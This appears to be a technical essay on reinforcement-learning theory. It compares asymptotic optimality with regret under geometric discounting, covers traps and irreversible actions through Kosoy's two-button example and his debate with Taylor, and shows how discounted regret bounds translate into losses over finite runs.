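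The two results are compatible because Orseau fixes the agent and then picks an environment that changes after the agent has stopped exploring, while Kosoy fixes the environment and then lengthens the horizon until the agent explores enough. Proposition 1 also doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, which isn't learnable because in some of them a single wrong action carries a permanent penalty.

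For the bird, the two criteria differ most when lever B starts giving seeds at step 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the missed seeds add only 0.00002 to the regret, because step 1,000 is ten horizons away. At γ = 0.9999, the change comes after a tenth of a horizon and the bird still misses it, so its regret is about 0.45. With this prior, the bird is certain to discover the change only if its horizon is longer than 2⁹⁹⁹ steps. The regret vanishes in the limit, but the horizons required are longer than any real agent could have. A prior that gave more weight to late changes would make the required horizon far shorter.

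A Bayesian agent can also keep learning within a single run if its horizon grows. Leike describes a theorem of Hutter's that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states if the horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the agent can always return to where it started. Exploring one to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which become a vanishing share of the growing horizon.

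The theorem fails if the horizon stays bounded, because a prior can then make the agent expect such a bad outcome from leaving its current routine that it never does. Letting γ approach 1 gives the same extra time to explore as making a single agent more patient over time, but does so across a series of agents, each with a fixed γ.

### What speaks for optimality in time

An advantage of the time-based criterion is that it concerns a single agent that someone could in principle build and run. A designer cannot use a limit in γ to determine whether a system with γ = 0.99 will keep improving.

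Optimality in time is also achievable in far more classes. In Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for about a horizon. Leike proves that the expected gap under this method tends to 0 in every countable class of environments, whatever the discounting. The class can include random environments and environments with permanent damage, for which vanishing regret may be impossible.

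Thompson sampling avoids the good enough effect because it keeps acting on hypotheses that are unlikely but not yet ruled out. This lowers its reward in the short run. In the example with ten unknown arms, it searches for the best one even at γ = 0.99, where the search loses more reward than it gains.

Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial and objective standard for reinforcement learning in general environments, because the alternatives are either trivial, dependent on the prior or unachievable in general. His thesis also proves that asymptotic optimality leads to sublinear regret under two conditions, where regret is the undiscounted reward lost over the first m steps compared with the best policy for those steps.

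One condition is that the discount weights must be positive and decreasing, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the time elapsed. Geometric discounting meets this condition because its horizon doesn't grow.

Geometric discounting causes problems for the other condition, recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values at step t tends to 0 as t grows.

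If it takes ten unrewarded steps to get back from a bad state to a good one, the agent loses 9.6% of the value at γ = 0.99, whether this happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. For the loss to shrink to zero over time at a fixed discount, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. Even POMDPs in which the agent can always get back to a good state generally don't allow this.

Leike's alternative gives step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow roughly as √t. The same ten-step detour then loses about 5% of the value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. With this discount, every finite-state POMDP in which the agent can always recover meets the condition. The theorem gives a useful regret guarantee for a single run, but mainly for agents that become more patient over time, and it gives no rate.

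In environments with traps, the broader coverage is worth less than it seems. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside, so an agent either gets caught or isn't asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues similarly that an agent that is sure to find the best policy when there are no traps will end up in a trap when there are.

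## Irreversible actions and a separate policy for each discount

By Kosoy's measure, an agent that falls into a trap has high regret no matter how long its horizon is, so there are classes of environments that no policy family can learn. Kosoy gave a simple example in the 2018 discussion of the learning-theoretic agenda.

### Two buttons

A panel has two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to Heaven forever and the other to Hell forever, and the agent can only find out which is which by pressing one. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to Hell. Button A leads to Heaven in environment X, and button B does in environment Y.

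Suppose that every step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. The best policy for X presses A at once and has a utility of 1, and the best policy for Y does the same with B. For any given policy, let a be the probability that it presses A first and b the probability that it presses B first. These probabilities are the same in X and Y, because the agent observes the same things in both until it presses a button. The policy's utility is at most a in X and at most b in Y, and a + b is at most 1, so

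regret in X + regret in Y ≥ (1 − a) + (1 − b) ≥ 1.

At every γ, therefore, at least one of the two regrets is 1/2 or more, so no policy family can make both tend to 0. An agent that immediately presses a button at random has a regret of exactly 1/2 in each environment, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

Each environment is learnable on its own, but the pair is not, and neither is any larger class that contains it. The bird with two levers doesn't know which option is better either, but it loses only one step on a failed try. A prior doesn't solve the problem. If it gives X a weight of 99%, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A and has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret in Y is 1.

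Kosoy had described the general pattern a year earlier in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an action is a trap in some environments and necessary for the best result in others, and the agent doesn't know in advance which kind it is in, no method can guarantee optimal behaviour.

Whether there is a trap also depends on which uncertainty counts as the agent's ignorance and which as chance. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven. Then there is only one environment, and its best policy has an expected utility of 1/2. Pressing either button achieves this, so the regret is 0 and, as Kosoy notes, there is no trap. The agent's prospects are the same as if it gave X and Y equal prior weight, but here even the best policy can't depend on how the coin will land.

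### Letting the risk shrink with the horizon

Now suppose the agent has no time limit and can look at a sign above the panel. Each time it looks, the sign shows the name of one of the buttons, which is the right one 90% of the time, independently of earlier looks. An agent that looks five times and presses the button shown most often has a 0.86% chance of going to Hell. Every four extra looks reduce this risk roughly ninefold.

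An anytime policy, which is fixed in advance and judged at every horizon, can't make full use of the sign. If it never presses a button, it gets no reward. If it does press one, it does so after a finite number of looks, so there is always some chance that the sign was misleading. A policy that presses the wrong button with probability p loses about pT on average over the next T steps, which is a fixed share of the available reward.

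In a policy family, the agent can look more often when its horizon is longer. The table compares such a family with a policy that always looks five times. The losses are the expected rewards missed over the T steps after the press.

| Horizon T | Loss with 5 looks | Looks in the family | Risk of the wrong button | Loss in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 5 | 0.86% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 9 | 0.089% | 0.89 |
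| 10,000 | 86 | 13 | 0.0099% | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 856 | 17 | 0.0011% | 1.1 |

The agent also loses one step of reward each time it looks. At a horizon of 100,000 steps, the family loses about 18 rewards and the fixed policy about 860. The family's regret tends to 0, while the fixed policy's regret never falls below about 0.0086. So the sign makes the pair of environments learnable, but no anytime policy learns the pair.

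A reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raised this problem. The adviser in that post always has some probability of choosing a harmful action. The reader argued that the agent would therefore fall into a trap with positive probability, so its total loss would grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy answered that this is true of a fixed policy, but that the agent's and adviser's policies both depend on the time scale t. The probability p(t) of falling into a trap tends to 0 as t grows, so the loss p(t)·t grows more slowly than t. This answers the objection only because the theorem's adviser becomes more careful as the horizon grows, unlike a human adviser with the same small error rate at every horizon.

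A family of policies can also cover more environments as the horizon grows. Kosoy uses this in the same post to prove that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. For example, the family might use a policy that does well in the first ten environments on a list, and switch to one that does well in the first hundred only when the horizon is long enough for regret to be small in all hundred. An unlearnable countable class must therefore have an unlearnable finite subset, as with the two buttons.

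### A known environment with no good anytime policy

Even an agent that knows its environment completely may need a different policy for each discount factor. Kosoy points out that a family of such policies can always learn a single environment, while one fixed policy may be unable to achieve sublinear regret in it.

Suppose the agent makes one irrevocable choice between options A and B. Time is divided into blocks. Block 1 ends at step 10, and each later block ends at the square of the step where the previous one ended, so blocks 2, 3 and 4 end at steps 100, 10,000 and 100 million. Option A gives a reward of 1 at every step in even-numbered blocks and nothing in odd-numbered ones. Option B does the reverse. The agent knows all this.

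| Horizon | Block containing the horizon | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.085 | 0.915 |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 trillion | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

A family of policies that chooses the better option at each γ has no regret. An anytime policy has to choose A with the same probability a at every horizon, so its regret is about a when the horizon is deep inside an odd-numbered block and about 1 − a when it is deep inside an even-numbered one. At least one of a and 1 − a is 1/2 or more, and both kinds of block recur forever, so the regret doesn't tend to 0.

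The blocks have to grow this fast for the example to work so clearly. In an example from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in runs that only double in length, so the average reward so far swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Geometric discounting makes the swings smaller because it spreads the weight over several runs. If A and B alternated in this way, their utilities would differ by less than 0.006 at long horizons, and either choice would be nearly optimal. When each block is far longer than all the earlier ones together, almost all the weight can fall within a single block.

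Renault (2011), in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, distinguishes between planning for a number of steps that is "large and known" and one that is "large and unknown". In one of his examples, the agent chooses a speed once and then moves along a line at that speed until it reaches the far end. It gets a reward of 1 at every step in the middle third and 0 elsewhere. If it knows the number of steps, it can choose a speed that takes it to the end of the middle third on the last step, so it spends half its time in the middle third and its average reward is at least 1/2. But at any fixed speed, the agent either never reaches the middle third or eventually leaves it for good, so its average reward tends to 0 as the number of steps grows, even if it chose the speed at random.

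### One policy for all sufficiently patient discounts

Both examples need infinitely many states. In the block example the state has to include the step number, and Renault's line has a continuum of positions. With finitely many states, anytime policies do much better.

In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002) proved that for every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, and every ε > 0, there is a single policy whose utility is within ε of the best at every γ above some threshold. The same policy is within ε of the best average reward over n steps if n is large enough. If the agent can see the state, an older theorem by David Blackwell gives a policy that is exactly optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

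In a POMDP, the agent's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each state, contains everything relevant about the past. If two beliefs are close, the agent can expect nearly the same reward from both at every horizon. When there are finitely many states, one can choose a finite set of beliefs so that every possible belief is close to one of them. A longer horizon therefore can't keep leading to entirely new situations, as it does with the alternating blocks. Renault builds a near-optimal policy from longer and longer stretches. After a short preparation, each stretch has a good average reward at whatever step the run ends, and the agent finishes the stretch with a belief from which it can still do nearly as well.

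Renault also extended the theorem to infinite sets of actions and observations. *A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) covers every sufficiently patient way of weighting the steps, including geometric discounting and plain averages. But the restriction to finitely many states matters. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin with countably many states, where no single policy is close to optimal at all long horizons.

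In these theorems the agent knows its POMDP, so they are about planning rather than learning. But they also apply to any finite learnable class of such POMDPs. If the class has N members, each with a prior weight of 1/N, we can treat the whole class as one larger POMDP whose hidden state includes which member is the true environment.

The theorem gives a single policy whose average utility is within ε/(2N) of the best for all γ close enough to 1. Because the class is learnable, the average regret of the Bayes-optimal policies also falls below ε/(2N). The single policy therefore has an average regret below ε/N. Its regret in each environment is at most N times its average regret, so it is below ε. For finite classes of this kind, an anytime policy can bring regret below any fixed tolerance. A separate policy for each discount factor may be needed only to bring regret to 0.

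In the example with the sign and the two buttons, a policy that always looks at the sign 13 times has a regret of about 0.0001 at every very long horizon. Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether one policy can be within ε of the best for every ε at once. No policy can do this in the button example, because any policy that ever presses a button has a fixed risk of pressing the wrong one.

Their own example has no trap. In one version of it, a machine has a start button that works half the time and a lever that gives a reward only if the machine is running. The agent can't see whether the machine is running. If it presses start eight times and then pulls the lever forever, there is a 0.4% chance that it never gets a reward. If it instead keeps returning to the start button, less and less often, the chance that the machine is still off tends to 0, and so does the share of steps spent pressing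 start. This single policy has vanishing regret. It isn't exactly optimal, because the agent could always gain by making a later press earlier.

In another of Renault's examples, the agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1/2 at each step. With probability α it moves to a state that gives 1 forever, and with probability α² to a state that gives −1 forever. Otherwise it stays put and gets nothing. If it always chooses α = 0.01, it leaves after about 100 steps on average and ends up in the bad state about 1% of the time. A smaller α reduces the risk but makes the agent wait longer. Any single policy that ever tries to leave has a fixed risk of getting stuck in the bad state. If each horizon T has its own policy, with α = 1/√T, both the risk and the share of time spent waiting tend to 0 as T grows.

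### Restarting with longer horizons

A common way to turn a policy family into an anytime policy is to restart with longer and longer horizons. The agent follows the policy for a horizon of 1 step, then forgets what it has learned and follows the policy for a horizon of 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on.

This works well for bandits. Suppose that a run of length L loses √L in reward. After the run of 8,192 steps, the agent has taken 16,383 steps and lost about 307, while a policy designed for that total length would have lost 128. The ratio stays at about 2.4 as the runs get longer, so the total loss still grows only as the square root of time. Restarting loses little reward because the arms' rewards do not depend on what the agent did before, so each new run has the same prospects as the first.

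With the two buttons, a policy designed for a horizon of one step has no time to look at the sign, so it presses a button at random, and the agent then stays in Heaven or Hell forever. Starting with a horizon of 10,000 steps would reduce the risk of Hell to about 0.01%, but the later, more cautious policies couldn't reduce it further. If an environment has many traps, the agent can be more careful in each new run, but it may already have fallen into one in an early run. If the probability of this is p, the agent's expected loss still grows at least in proportion to pT.

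### What counts as a trap

In the 2018 discussion, Kosoy defined a trap, to a first approximation, as an action that loses long-term value in expectation. For a Markov decision process with finitely many states, let V_γ(s) be the highest expected utility the agent can achieve from state s, and let Q_γ(s, a) be the highest it can achieve if it first takes action a. The action is a trap in state s if

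lim Q_γ(s, a) < lim V_γ(s) as γ → 1.

Pressing the button to Hell is a trap, because its value is 0 and the other button's value is 1 at every γ. An action that loses the agent 1,000 steps of reward but has no other effect is not a trap, because the loss in value shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In every state, at least one action is not a trap, because the best action loses nothing.

The definition came up when Kosoy proposed considering only environments where some basic policy avoids traps. Jessica Taylor objected that this would exclude any world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, because such a world can't return from a high-entropy state to a low-entropy one. Kosoy replied that the proposal excludes no particular environment, since any environment is learnable on its own. Also, by Kosoy's definition, an action that leads to a state the agent can't leave is a trap only if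 it loses value compared with the alternatives.

But this makes the definition uninformative when the agent can't avoid losing everything in the end. Kosoy's example is the heat death of the universe. Suppose Heaven and Hell both end after a million steps, and all later rewards are 0. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, the right button has a utility of almost 1 and the wrong one 0. At a horizon of a billion steps, the right button has a utility of 0.001. In the limit both utilities are 0, so neither button is a trap. Regret tends to 0 whichever button the agent presses, so the pair of environments is now learnable, even though an agent that presses the wrong button still gets none of the reward it could have had.

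Kosoy responds by moving from the limit to a fixed discount factor, where a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. This makes traps a matter of degree. Losing the first 1,000 steps of a run removes over 99.99% of the value at γ = 0.99, 9.5% at γ = 0.9999 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999999. Kosoy compares this to computer science, where researchers usually begin with how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, though they ultimately care about inputs of particular sizes.

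### Whether to give up asymptotic optimality

Kosoy had raised the two buttons as a problem for Taylor. A learnable class can't contain both X and Y, so Kosoy asked what assumption about the world would rule out at least one of them.

Taylor wouldn't rule out either. Taylor proposed giving up asymptotic optimality and instead building something more like AIXI, which acts on a fixed prior and has no guarantee across a broad class of environments. The hard part would then be finding a prior that works well in the actual world. Taylor thought learning theory could help with this, but didn't expect it to directly produce an algorithm people would be happy to trust with big decisions.

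The button example is a good argument for this view. If the evidence favours X by 99 to 1, the agent should press A. Expected utility under the prior supports this choice, since it is 0.99 for pressing A and 0.01 for pressing B. Learnability gives no reason to press A, because no policy family meets the standard for the pair.

Taylor argued that many of civilization's most important decisions are similar. People avoid nuclear war by thinking about it, because they can't find out by trial and error how bad it would be. Suppose an agent gives 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would remove other destructive technologies for a long time. Under Thompson sampling, the agent would act on this hypothesis 5% of the time and start a war. Taylor expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes, but doubted that any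 asymptotically optimal agent could both be useful and avoid them.

Kosoy suggested designing an agent so that the first hypothesis it discards is the one in favour of war, because the agent's initial policy would do especially badly if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy also hoped to describe environments where an agent can learn enough about each danger before reaching it. Perhaps our world is one of these, since evolution has not produced anything that destroyed all life in billions of years, and a single person or small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap.

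Taylor answered that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of people die would be unacceptable even if humanity could recover. Kosoy also admitted that the assumption might amount only to assuming that the prior is learnable.

One of Kosoy's two reasons for keeping regret bounds anyway was computational. A real agent can only approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, even for a few small Markov decision processes. If the environments have no traps, Thompson sampling comes close to the Bayes-optimal result as γ approaches 1, and it is feasible for a small number of hypotheses that are each easy to plan for. Kosoy thought that no feasible method comes this close for classes in general, but had no proof and wanted to see the claim proved or disproved. If it is right, even Taylor's weaker standard may be infeasible to meet when there are traps.

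The other reason is that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent animals outcompete animals that rely on instinct, and why humans can solve problems in conditions very different from the narrow range they evolved in. Kosoy found this easier to explain if intelligence works in all or most environments of some broad kind, and not just on average over a prior. A Bayesian agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world. For example, an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might send it to Hell never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise.

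Suppose the agent gets 0.5 per step if it keeps its arm down. If it lifts its arm, it goes to Hell with probability 20% and otherwise gets 0.6 per step. Lifting the arm has an expected utility of 0.48, so the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't do it at any γ. If lifting the arm is in fact safe, the agent's regret is 0.1 however long its horizon is. The bird would try lever B if its horizon were long enough, but a longer horizon doesn't make this agent lift its arm, because the possible loss grows with the horizon as fast as the possible gain.

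Taylor replied that many priors arise through evolution and those that work survive, so it's no coincidence that animals have priors suited to our world. Kosoy accepted this, but asked why there is a simple prior that works in our world at all. If the laws of physics are simple, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing them. Kosoy knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, and thought that an evolved prior, too, would have to be approximately learnable for an animal to act well on it.

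Taylor's argument is stronger as advice on how to act. An agent that has to press one of the buttons needs some way to choose, and a standard that no policy can meet doesn't provide one. Kosoy's explanatory argument instead concerns why some agents do well in worlds they didn't know in advance. It supports using learnability as part of a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that an agent should ignore environments with traps when deciding what to do. The computational argument would apply to both questions, but it rests on an unproved conjecture.

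A result in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines parts of both positions. Kosoy considers an adviser who is unsure of the environment and acts on its own beliefs. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent's expected utility approaches the best achievable given those beliefs. With the buttons, an adviser who considers X and Y equally likely is in the same position as someone facing the fair coin, so pressing either button is optimal given the adviser's beliefs. Kosoy calls this "arguably the best we can expect". The agent still has a 50% chance of Hell, which only better information about the buttons could reduce.

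## What a bound at one discount says about a finite run

Each policy in a family is built for one discount factor γ. Kosoy's theorem on delegation, for example, constructs a policy for a given γ. The policy's regret at that discount already bounds how much reward it loses in a finite time, without taking a limit in γ. Suppose such a theorem guarantees a regret of at most 0.02 at γ = 0.999, where the horizon is 1,000 steps.

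### A life of random length

If the run continues after each step with probability γ, the agent's expected total reward equals the discounted sum of rewards without the factor 1 − γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) takes this identity from Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes.

The identity holds for both the best policy and the agent's, so regret divided by 1 − γ is the expected reward the agent loses over the run. A regret of 0.02 at γ = 0.999 means an expected loss of 20 units of reward in a run that lasts 1,000 steps on average. This loss is relative to a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment but not of when the run will end.

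Lifetimes vary a lot around this average. At γ = 0.999, half of all runs end within 693 steps and a tenth within about 105, while 5% last longer than 3,000. The expected loss averages over all these lifetimes, so it can hide what happens at a particular time. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent is certain to survive until some step m and certain to be dead from then on. If m is 3,000, the agent is alive with probability 95% at a random time drawn from the distribution above. A safety rule that requires 95% survival at that random time would accept this agent, although it never lives past step 3,000.

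For machines, a realistic lifetime can put γ very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that a controller adjusts hourly and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This implies that γ is about 0.999998 and the horizon is about 56 years.

The reading assumes that the agent can't affect when its run ends. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples are someone shutting down a robot and weather causing an engine to fail. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the end depends on states or actions. If a robot can break itself, the environment should include a broken state that gives no more reward.

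### Cutting off the tail

The steps from step N onward carry a share γᴺ of the total weight. Since ln γ is at most −(1 − γ), this share is at most e^(−(1 − γ)N), which equals ε when

N = ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so those received after the first N steps add at most ε to the utility. Setting these later rewards to 0 lowers both the best achievable utility and the agent's utility by between 0 and ε, so the regret changes by at most ε.

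For a regret of 0.02, a tolerance of 0.002 seems reasonable. At γ = 0.999, this gives N = 6,215, so the agent's first 6,215 steps determine its regret to within 0.002. Someone who knows the environment could check the guarantee by simulating many runs of that length. Simulation couldn't check asymptotic optimality in time, because that doesn't depend on any finite part of the run. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only 2.3 horizons to the length of each run.

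### From discounted loss to a fixed number of steps

Discounting still gives the steps before the cut-off unequal weights. For bandits, one can convert the regret into a plain average over a fixed number of steps. Let δₙ be the average reward of the best arm minus the expected reward of the agent's pull at step n. This difference is never negative. The best policy always pulls the best arm, at every discount factor, so

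regret = (1 − γ)(δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …).

Suppose that the horizon T = 1/(1 − γ) is a whole number. For every n below T, the weight γⁿ is at least (1 − 1/T)^(T−1), which is never less than 1/e. Multiplying the weighted losses by e therefore gives at least the unweighted ones:

δ₀ + … + δ_{T−1} ≤ e(δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γ^(T−1)δ_{T−1}) ≤ e × regret/(1 − γ) = eT × regret.

The second inequality adds the losses after step T, which cannot decrease the sum because none of them is negative. Dividing by T shows that the average loss over the first T steps is at most e times the discounted regret. In the example, this bound is 0.054 per step, or 54 rewards over 1,000 steps.

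The factor e is needed only if the agent loses all its reward just before the end of the horizon. If it loses the same amount at every step, its average loss equals its regret. A learner usually loses most at the start. If all its losses fall in the first 50 steps, its average loss over 1,000 steps is at most 0.021.

The same argument works for a run of any length N, where the total loss is at most T × regret/γ^(N−1). With a regret of 0.02 at γ = 0.999, the bounds are:

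| Steps | Bound on total loss | Bound on average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 33 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 0.054 |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0.074 |
| 5,000 | 2,973 | 0.59 |

The bound on the average is lowest when the run lasts about one horizon. At 100 steps, the agent may already have lost nearly all of its 20 rewards. At 5,000 steps, the bound is almost useless because losses that late add little to regret. An agent that always pulls the best arm for 5,000 steps and then switches forever to an arm whose reward is 1 lower has a regret of only 0.007.

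The opposite conversion starts from an anytime policy whose total loss L_N over the first N steps is at most C√N for every N. The loss at step n is L_{n+1} − L_n. Grouping the terms by L_N instead of by δₙ, which mathematicians call summation by parts, gives

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (1 − γ)(L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + …).

On the right, L_N has weight (1 − γ)γ^(N−1), which is the probability that the random life lasts exactly N steps. The sum is therefore at most C times the average of √N over all lifetimes. For long horizons, this average is close to (√π/2)√T, or about 0.89/√(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives

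regret ≤ about 0.89 × C × √(1 − γ).

If C is 2, the regret is at most 0.056 at γ = 0.999 and 0.018 at γ = 0.9999. Converting the first figure back with the factor e bounds the average loss at 0.15 per step over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.063 in the original bound. Converting to discounted regret and back therefore preserves the exponent but multiplies the constant by 2.4.

This conversion needs a bound at every N, not just at the horizon. An agent that makes no mistakes for 1,000 steps and then always pulls an arm that pays 1 less than the best arm has a discounted regret of 0.37 at γ = 0.999. The result also holds outside bandits. In any environment, let L_N be the agent's loss compared with the best policy for exactly N steps. The best discounted policy can't do better than that policy over N steps, so the discounted regret is at most (1 − γ) times the average of L_N over lifetimes N,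 and the same bound follows.

### When the best plan starts with a loss

Converting discounted regret to regret over a fixed run can fail in Markov decision processes, because the best policy may give up reward early to get more later. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, give an example with two regions joined by a chain of N states. Rewards are between 0 and 1 in the first region and between 2 and 3 in the second, and every state on the chain gives a reward of −1. An agent that starts in the first region should cross if it has far more than N steps left, but should stay if it has N or fewer.

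In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, the first region always gives 0.5, the second always gives 1, and the crossing takes 690 steps without reward. The agent knows all this and chooses between two plans.

| Plan | Utility at γ = 0.999 | Total over 1,000 steps | Total over 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cross at once | 0.5014 | 310 | 1,310 |

Compared with crossing, staying gains 0.5 at each of the first 690 steps and loses 0.5 at every later step. Crossing is the best discounted plan and so has no regret, but it collects 190 fewer rewards than staying over 1,000 steps. Staying has a regret of only 0.0014, because its gains and losses nearly cancel in the discounted sum, but it falls 310 rewards behind crossing over 2,000 steps. In a bandit, a policy with no regret could not lose anything, but that argument fails here because it relies on there being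 no gains to cancel the losses.

The argument can be repaired if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Suppose the best long-run average reward is ρ from every state, and let the bias span H be the largest difference that the starting state makes to the long-run total reward under the best policy. Then no policy can collect more than Nρ + H in N steps from any starting state. In the example, H is 690 if the agent can cross in both directions.

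Let D_N be Nρ minus the agent's expected total over N steps.

1. D_N is never below −H, and after step T it is never below D_T − H, because the agent can't make up more than H. The average of D_N over the random lifetime is therefore at least γ^(T−1)D_T − H.

2. By summation by parts, this average equals ρ/(1 − γ) minus the agent's unscaled discounted value. It is at most T × regret + H, because the best discounted value is at most H below ρ/(1 − γ).

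3. Together, these give D_T ≤ e(T × regret + 2H). The best policy for exactly T steps collects at most Tρ + H, so the agent's average loss against it is at most

e × regret + (2e + 1)H/T.

With H = 690, the second term is 4.4 at a horizon of 1,000 steps, which makes the bound useless, but only 0.004 at a million steps. A discounted guarantee carries over to a fixed run when the horizon is much longer than the detour that loses the most reward. Kosoy's bound for delegation contains a quantity closely related to the bias span, which measures how much reward a mistake can lose if it isn't fatal.

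Kosoy has said that the theorems in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* work about the same with a sharp cut-off, where rewards count fully up to time t and not at all afterwards. But the policies for a sharp cut-off can differ from those for a discount, so this doesn't imply that the same policy does well by both measures at a given horizon. In the example with two regions, neither plan does well at both 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

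### Regret along the agent's own path

Liu and Su used their example to argue that an agent with little time should be more short-sighted, and that the measure of regret should reflect this. They therefore proposed γ-regret, the measure that Zamir and colleagues also use. In symbols, it adds up, over a run of T steps,

(1 − γ)V*(s_t) − r_t,

where V*(s_t) is the best unscaled discounted value from the agent's current state. Here T no longer has to equal the horizon, so a researcher can fix γ and let T grow. If T stays fixed and γ approaches 1 instead, γ-regret becomes the ordinary regret against the best long-run average from each state.

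He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use a slightly different sum. At each step, they take the best discounted value available from the agent's current state and subtract the discounted value the agent will achieve, then add up these differences over all steps. By an inequality of Liu and Su, this sum multiplied by 1 − γ differs from γ-regret by at most 1/(1 − γ), which is one horizon's worth of reward. That difference hardly matters in a run of a million horizons, but in a run of one horizon it can be as large as the most the agent could earn.

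Weak asymptotic optimality requires the average of He and colleagues' shortfalls to approach zero. If their regret grows more slowly than T at a fixed γ, the agent meets that criterion, but the guarantee has the criterion's weaknesses. An agent that presses the wrong one of the two buttons goes to Hell, and its regret by Kosoy's measure is 1, the maximum. Its γ-regret is 1 for the first step and 0 for every later step, because no policy could get any reward in Hell. After a million steps, its average γ-regret is 0.000001.

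He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, so a bound on regret as they define it doesn't ensure that the agent learns a good policy. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted problems.

Kosoy makes a similar objection to a common measure of regret in episodes, which compares the agent with the best policy for the current episode and takes everything before that episode as given. An agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret by this measure. Kosoy argues that algorithms that achieve such regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter. That would be unacceptable for an agent that controls a spaceship or performs surgery, unless it could first train in a reliable simulation.

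These bounds are also informative only for very long runs. The regret that He and colleagues measure can never exceed T/(1 − γ), but the main term of their upper bound is larger than this until the run is at least 3,600 horizons long, or 3.6 million steps at γ = 0.999. The theorem therefore gives no information about the first horizon, where most of the weight in Kosoy's regret lies.

Later work still makes the comparison along the agent's own path, but defines it in different ways. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) scores the agent's current policy at each step as if the agent would follow it forever. He et al. instead give the agent credit for improvements it will make later. The 2023 paper says this should make regret smaller under their definition, but notes that there is no formal conversion between the two.

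Zamir and colleagues return to Liu and Su's definition and prove a bound that depends on how much the best discounted value varies between states, rather than on the horizon, as earlier bounds did. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, this variation is at most 2H at every γ, so a longer horizon no longer makes the bound worse. This makes γ-regret useful for problems without discounting.

### Average reward through a discounted problem

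In an average-reward problem, the agent's regret over T steps is Tρ minus the reward it collects. Discounted problems are easier to solve because repeated updates of the estimated values converge at a known speed, so several recent algorithms solve a discounted problem instead. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains that this works because, as γ approaches 1, the weights in the normalized discounted sum decay more slowly and the sum approaches the plain average of the rewards.

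The discount factor has to suit the length of the run. One of the bounds in *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) contains the terms

T(1 − γ)D + K/(1 − γ),

where D limits how many steps the agent needs on average to get from any state to any other, and K is the number of times it revises its plan. The first term is the cost of being too short-sighted. The second grows with the horizon. Their sum is smallest when 1 − γ = √(K/(TD)). For a million steps with D = 10 and K = 40, this gives γ = 0.998, a horizon of only 500 steps. Each term is then 20,000, and together they add 0.04 per step to the bound. If the horizon were as long as the run, the second term alone would be 40 million, far more than the agent could lose.

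Zamir and colleagues can make the horizon as long as the run because their bound on γ-regret doesn't grow with it. They prove that

average-reward regret ≤ (1 − γ) × (variation in V*) × T + γ-regret.

With γ = 1 − 1/T, the first term equals the variation in V*, which is at most 2H. If H is 50, replacing the average with a discounted sum adds at most 100 to the bound, however long the run is.

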